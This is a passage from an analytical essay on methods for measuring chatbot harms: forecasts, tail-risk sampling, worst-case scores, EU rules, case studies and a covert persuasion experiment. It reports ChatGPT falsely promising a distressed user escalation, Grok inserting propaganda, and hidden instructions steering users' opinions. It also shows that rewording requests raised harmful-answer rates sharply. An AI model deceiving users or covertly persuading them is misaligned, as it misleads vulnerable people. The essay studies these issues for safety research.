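*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Forecasts for 2025 alone were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, one of the two tests used in the cyber risk models, where the median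 forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

People also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. The elicitation protocol in the cyber study lets experts state their own level of confidence, which is meant to reduce this problem, but nobody has yet been able to compare their ranges with real outcomes.

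This record affects some parts of a risk model more than others. Murray and colleagues ask what attackers could do if AI reached a certain level, not when it will get there, so a wrong date does not make their answer wrong. But when progress is faster than forecast, their answer becomes relevant sooner. A company that treats the "all tasks completed" case as a distant possibility may face it within a year.

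It is harder to judge how much a better test score changes the world, and forecasters have little track record on that question. Todd notes one relevant success, that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment so far. Someone who had predicted the test scores perfectly and assumed that the economy would change just as fast would have been badly wrong. Crime could also change more slowly than test scores, or faster, since scammers don't need a legal department to approve a new tool.

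### Measuring rare outputs

Researchers can measure some factors in a risk model directly. In the toy model of bromide poisoning, *a* was the share of answers that name bromide without a warning. Anyone with access to the chatbot can estimate *a* by asking the question many times and counting those answers. This is harder when dangerous answers are very rare, and even very rare ones may matter because so many people use the product.

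Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For each request, they first took the one answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness turned on, and used an automated judge to look for harmful ones.

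| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who tried each request once would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. Some of the harmful answers in the right-hand column may be mistakes by the judge, since it could be wrong on any of the 10,000 tries.

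Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from the unsafe version and then correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the unsafe one:

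weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives the same answer once in five. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, an evaluator would see no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

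In practice, harmful answers vary and so do their weights, which makes the estimate noisier than it would be if the weights were equal. The method still matched the results from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on a small set of leading questions.

The most worrying result is how much the wording of a request matters. The researchers had another language model rephrase each request 25 times, without any attempt at trickery. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. The chance rose to 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk when the next user phrases the request differently.

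Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for a sample of questions and use those estimates to predict the worst case in a larger set. If one question in 1,000 has a risk above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one such question among 1,000 new ones is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Their predictions were accurate on questions they had held back. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the sample and the held-back set. Real users will also ask things that weren't in the sample.

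The method needs access to a model's weights, so only the company that owns a closed model can use it on that model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They suggest extending it to whole conversations by simulating the user's replies, but the estimate's accuracy would then depend on how closely the simulated user matches real users. For the bromide question, a developer could use the method today to estimate *a*, but not the other terms in the toy model.

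### The worst 5%

When researchers summarise harmfulness across many prompts, an average can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose two chatbots are tested on 100 prompts. The first gets a harm score of 0.1 on every prompt. The second gets 0 on 95 prompts and 2 on the other five. Both average 0.1, but most people would worry more about the second because its worst responses are much more harmful.

Financial analysts deal with this by averaging only the worst outcomes, typically the worst 5%. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply the measure to language models. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, and used three language models as judges to score each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combine the four scores, each between 0 and 1, like this:

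H = 1 − (1 − bias) × (1 − fairness) × (1 − ethics) × (1 − reliability)

An answer that scores 0.5 on two of them and 0 on the others gets H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Bad answers cluster just below 1 on this scale, so H is converted to −ln(1 − H), which has no upper limit and equals 1.39 in this example. The table shows five of the 11 models, and the worst 5% covers about 45 prompts.

| Model | Average score | Average of the worst 5% |
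|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The main results of Abhishek and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in measures of their worst behaviour. Ranking the 11 models by their averages gives the same order as ranking them by their worst 5%, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and the worst-case scores of those two differ by only 8%. The example of the two imaginary chatbots shows why it makes sense to look at the worst cases, but for these models and prompts a plain average would have led to nearly the same choice.

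The scores have other weaknesses, most of which Abhishek and colleagues point out. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. The scoring also makes a chatbot that refuses to answer look safe. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the worst 5% covers the worst prompts and would mostly miss the rare bad answers that Angell and colleagues look for. Abhishek and colleagues state that the scores are not real-world rates of harm and are suitable only for comparing models under the same test. A score of 3.5, for instance, could not be used in the scam calculation because it is not a probability or a sum of money.

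### What the EU asks of developers

Estimates like these are starting to have legal importance in Europe. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can choose to show compliance by other means, so the Code is voluntary even though the obligations are binding.

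Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs must identify the model's "systemic" risks, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process. The Code's list of systemic risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so bad medical advice is outside its main concerns.

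Risk modelling belongs to the analysis stage. Touzet and colleagues note that the Code calls for it. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the results should guide which tests a company runs, and that signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Companies must also estimate when they expect a future model to reach a higher level of risk than their existing models, and explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and a wide range would be wise given the forecasting record.

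The Code applies to models, not complete products, but signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. This partly covers the deployment setting, though a developer has limited ability to foresee what its customers will build.

Each company also writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the limit. Murray and colleagues report that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system for AI in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. If the risk estimates had errors as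 large as those in the cyber study, it would be hard to tell whether a company had met such a limit.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before these powers began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same team.

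The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how companies should divide the four jobs of overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Companies must also give the people doing these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

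## What each method gains and gives up

Neither companies nor an EU evaluation unit with 36 staff can apply every method to every product, so anyone choosing between methods has to consider what evidence each one needs and how it tends to go wrong.

| Method | Evidence needed | Question answered | Typical error | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-incident analysis | One case in detail, ideally with the conversation log | How did this harm happen? | Taking the cause of one case for the general cause | Anyone with the records, such as a doctor, a journalist or the developer |
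| Incident databases | Many public reports | What kinds of harm occur? | Reading counts as rates | Anyone |
| Usage-log studies | Very many conversations | How often does a behaviour appear? | Taking what a classifier detects for harm | Mainly the company; outsiders with public or donated logs |
| Simulations | Assumptions about users and chatbots | Could this mechanism produce the harm? | Taking a result of the assumptions for a fact about people | Anyone with some computing power |
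| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and of who controls what | Which states and actions could lead to harm? | Missing whatever lies outside the diagram | Company staff; outsiders in less detail |
| Quantitative risk models | Baseline rates, test scores and expert estimates | How likely is the harm, and how large? | Trusting a precise total built from uncertain steps | Teams that can recruit specialists |

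With all six methods, it is hard to establish how much of a harm would have happened without the AI system. Quantitative models produce an estimate, but much of it comes from expert judgement. A randomised experiment can measure this directly if the harm is mild enough to risk causing.

### Detail and generality

A single case can contain details that nobody would have thought to look for. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the million-word conversation in which Allan Brooks became convinced that he had found a world-changing formula. Adler had left OpenAI and worked as an outsider, with Brooks's permission. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered an alert. Adler calls these false promises. They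 suggest a specific fix, stopping the chatbot from claiming reporting powers it lacks.

A study of thousands of conversations could easily miss promises like the ones ChatGPT made to Brooks. Moore and colleagues had a code for chatbots that overstate their abilities, but their automated classifier applied it barely better than chance. However, Brooks's transcript cannot show how often ChatGPT makes such promises to other people.

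Collecting more cases in equal detail is a slow way to reach general results. Suppose ten features of a case matter, such as whether the user lives alone or whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and each is either present or absent. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Li and colleagues had 499 incidents, so at least 525 of the combinations would have no case. Researchers who want to generalize therefore have to ignore most of the details, and choose which to ignore before they know which matter.

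### Where to draw the boundary

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang argue for a wide boundary in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They object to "if-then" reasoning, in which a developer names a dangerous ability of a model and then works out how it might lead to harm. They want policymakers to take what they call a sociotechnical approach, starting from the harm and working backwards through the people, organisations and technology that help produce it.

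Mulligan and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The response focused on the broken levees, and New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and the new system did not fix them. Mulligan and colleagues fear that AI companies will similarly reduce one hazard after another without much reducing harm. For example, a content filter may work in short conversations while the model's safety training becomes less effective in long ones. They add that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable misuse, even if the contract forbids it. By that standard, a chatbot company could not excuse itself by citing its terms of service.

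The Katrina example shows that several causes contributed to the deaths, but not that spending on public services would have saved more lives than spending on levees. A harm with many causes may still have one that is far cheaper to fix than the others. Mulligan and colleagues accept that testing models is necessary and give good reasons to think it isn't enough, but they don't compare how much harm remains under each approach.

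Starting from a harm also requires that someone has already thought of that harm. An analyst working backwards from published lists of AI harms would have missed the flood of machine-written stories that Li and colleagues found in incident records.

A wide boundary can also make a claim hard to refute. Microsoft could have deleted Tay's "repeat after me" function and typed the phrase again to test whether the function produced the dictated tweets. The broader claim that the tweets came from Tay's design, its audience and the company's oversight acting together is probably true, but it would have been hard to refute this way. Someone who held this view could have blamed the audience if the tweets had continued, or said that the design had been part of the cause if they had stopped.

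A system-level risk model can be tested if it includes a specific claim that could be false. One such claim is that a chatbot's small influences add up over weeks of use, so testing a single conversation understates the danger.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) investigated what a subtler attempt could achieve.

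The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the ordinary chatbot for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

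The table gives the shift towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, from three questions | 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

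The covert effect was just detectable on the three-question measure, but the 1-point shift cannot be distinguished from zero. A shift of that size would change the minds of 10,000 out of a million users, though the data are also compatible with none or with 37,000. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In the field experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Four in ten people in that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

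That does not explain everything. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average shift would have been:

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

The measured shift was less than a fifth of the figure from laboratory studies. A passing remark was evidently much weaker than a conversation about the subject. This is not surprising, since the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A risk model that took its "accept" figure from the laboratory studies would have overestimated the effect about fivefold, even with perfect data on how many people the message reached.

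The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the covert effect days or weeks after most of the remarks. In an earlier test about social media with the same participants, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

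This is good evidence that a company could not change many minds about such a policy by quietly adding an instruction to its chatbot. Conditions favoured the persuader, since few people have firm views on basic income, it comes up easily in talk about work and money, and the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues also found that people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

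This result is weaker evidence about accumulation in general, because people had so few persuasive conversations. Those whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. The comparison is roughly between two persuasive conversations and one, which is far less exposure than Allan Brooks had when he spent 300 hours on a single idea.

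The experiment does not refute the feedback models of delusion either. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot agrees with what the user just said, whereas in the experiment it argued against the user's view. Brooks also brought up his formula himself, which gave the chatbot plenty of opportunities to influence him. Other possibilities remain untested, including a model its developer trained to persuade, or one that shows the same bias on hundreds of subjects for years. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

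Laboratory results on persuasion are still valid for the situation they describe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems changed people's views more reliably than world championship debaters and professional canvassers did. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts such findings but argues that nobody has found AI having this effect outside studies. That argument is weaker than the field experiment, since a successful covert campaign might go undetected, but both suggest that people rarely have the long political conversations with chatbots that laboratory studies arrange.

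### Vague concepts

"Dependence", "manipulation" and "distortion" are harder to measure than support for a payment of $1,500 a month, which is easy to ask about. Specialists in measurement argue that no amount of data can make up for a vague concept. They distinguish reliability, whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Two raters could agree perfectly about which messages restate what a user said, and counting those messages as sycophancy could still be a mistake.

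Suppose researchers survey 1,000 chatbot users about emotional dependence and find that 300 talk to the chatbot every day, 80 say they would badly miss it, and 15 neglect friends or work because of it. The share of dependent users is 30%, 8% or 1.5%, depending on which of these the researchers use to define dependence. Surveying more people would make each figure more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose a definition.

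Dependence still needs a definition when a study widens from testing whether a model encourages it to estimating it across a country. A quantitative risk model would multiply the chosen figure by its other inputs, so choosing 30% instead of 1.5% would make the total 20 times larger, even before errors in the other steps compound.

Anthropic (2026) describes how this problem arises. In the spring of 2026, the company let three outside research teams study how people use Claude. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. A badly worded question can put conversations in categories that misdescribe them, and the error is hard to catch because nobody may read the conversations.

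Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on the public WildChat collection, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that had worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat use is more casual and creative.

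The definitions matter as much as the wording. One of the teams, from Stanford, reported that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Many ordinary emails affect others, so the finding is less alarming than it may sound.

Researchers can avoid much of this by splitting a vague concept into parts that people can observe and reporting each part separately. The three dependence figures are all informative when each is labeled by what it measures, but researchers who report them this way can no longer say how common "dependence" is.

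### Who is responsible

A wide account of a harm can reveal people who could prevent it but would never appear in a study of the model. Mulligan and colleagues' main example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from companies to act against such images. Some model developers promised to remove nude images from training data for certain models. Payment companies promised to help cut off services to businesses that produce or publish abusive images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, promised to prohibit tools designed to make such images. Microsoft promised a trial that would remove from its search results copies of images that victims had reported.

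Mulligan and colleagues also suggest that dataset makers are better placed than model developers to remove such images, because cleaning a dataset once helps every model that uses it. They would involve organisations that work with victims, since these keep databases of known images and are trusted by the people pictured. These proposals seem sensible, but the essay describes what companies promised and what the law requires, and doesn't show whether fewer women have come to harm.

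Because system-level models include many contributing causes, they can let everyone involved avoid responsibility. In the bromide case, the chatbot's developer could blame the online seller, the seller could blame the customer, and the customer could blame the chatbot. Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A list of ten contributing causes does not show how to divide the blame, and a company facing a lawsuit has an incentive to make the list as long as possible.

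Responsibility depends not only on what caused the harm but also on who could have foreseen it and who could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky could therefore hold Microsoft responsible for Tay without settling why the bot wrote what it did. A system-level account can include this judgement if it shows who is in charge of each safeguard, as an STPA control diagram does.

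Mulligan and colleagues partly address this. They would give each task to whoever has the right mix of independence, expertise, practical capacity and ability to represent the people affected, and they would make the companies that deploy AI answerable for the uses they choose. But they also want more outsiders to help prevent harm, which requires a clearer division of duties. If a victims' organisation, a dataset maker and a model developer share the job of keeping abusive images out of a model, and some get through, it may be harder to establish who failed.

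They argue for outside assessors because companies that assess themselves have expertise and access but lack independence. Research on corporate behaviour also suggests that companies' routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. The company that might be responsible for a harm also tends to hold the evidence about who is responsible.

### Who can see the usage data

Companies can read their users' conversations, but they may not act on them in time. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI had only a few people searching through millions of messages, and they could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

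The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US non-profit, described three ways for outsiders to learn about usage: users can donate their data, companies can publish summary statistics, or companies can give researchers direct access. Outsiders have since tried all three, and each has had different problems.

Donation gives researchers the full text of conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people chose to share through a data company in return for payment. But donors decide what to share and may well leave out conversations they are ashamed of. Much of what they share can also be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing those that were too short or were role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

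Summary statistics cover far more people, but as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) points out, nobody outside the company can verify them. For example, outsiders can question the method behind OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but they cannot repeat the count.

Anthropic's pilot with the three teams was a form of direct access, although the teams never saw raw conversations. Each team used Anthropic's analysis tool on roughly 250,000 of them. The agreements allowed Anthropic to review the results only for user privacy, confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. "Accuracy" could be interpreted broadly in a dispute, but the agreements explicitly allow the teams to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company removed or altered less than 5% of categories in each study,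 mostly to avoid revealing how people had evaded its safeguards, and told the researchers when it did so.

The three projects looked at how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers. None was mainly about harm. A similar project on delusions would have about 190 relevant conversations in a sample of 250,000, at the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the researchers would see only a category and a percentage. They could not read the conversations to check whether they belonged in the category, or follow the users into the next week. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, says that clinicians most need such long-term records, with names removed, and do not have them.

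Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. But the restrictions usually limit outsiders to either detail about a few volunteers or totals for many people, while company staff can have both.

Velez and colleagues avoided the problem by running their own service, which recorded 92,308 conversations in the covert group alone. Running a service takes a grant and months of work, and participants paid for ten conversations a week may not behave like ordinary users. But it lets outsiders choose the question, change the chatbot and keep the data.

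### Combining methods

The methods fail in different ways, so researchers can use one to supply what another lacks. Detailed cases suggest the structure of a risk model: which steps lead to the harm and who takes part in them. Usage logs and experiments then provide the rates at which those steps occur. Finally, the researchers predict something about future incidents and wait to see whether the prediction holds.

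The covert persuasion study comes close to this. The Grok incident suggested a path from a company changing its chatbot's instructions, to the chatbot raising a subject, to the user's opinion shifting. The study measured how often the subject came up and how much users' opinions shifted. For ordinary use, Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

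Together these give a rough model that could be shown to be wrong. On the researchers' own service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and economic problems in 1.8%, so a chatbot with similar instructions about abortion would have about a forty-fifth as many chances to persuade users. People also tend to hold firmer views on abortion. The model therefore implies that covert persuasion about abortion would have almost no effect. If another chatbot started to push a political view, researchers could survey its users and its rivals' users before and after the change. A large difference in how far the two groups' opinions moved would count against the model. Velez and colleagues did not run such a test on a new incident.

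*When Chatbots Accommodate* combines two kinds of evidence more simply, using the donated transcripts alongside 386 from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The donated conversations are realistic, but they do not record how the user or the platform had configured the chatbot. In the controlled study, the researchers knew the configuration, but they had chosen the chatbot themselves. A pattern that appears in both sets of transcripts is less likely to result from the weaknesses of either.

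An incident can test a model only if it was not used to build the model. An analyst who draws a diagram of delusional conversations from Brooks's transcript cannot then count Brooks's case as a successful prediction. Public records also leave out most events. If a model predicts 100 injuries and a database contains 40, the model may be wrong, or 60 injuries may have gone unrecorded.

A safer prediction compares two counts that the filters should affect about equally. For example, a model of feedback loops might predict that a chatbot update that reduces flattery will halve delusion reports while reports of bad medical advice stay level. If press attention to chatbots rose in the same month, both counts would probably rise, but the ratio between them would still help test the prediction.

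Companies could run such tests sooner and with far better data than anyone else. Moore and colleagues want companies to share their data on harmful cases with researchers and public health authorities. They also ask companies to commit to publishing the results of their safety experiments, whatever the outcome. Without that commitment, a company could publish only the predictions that came true.
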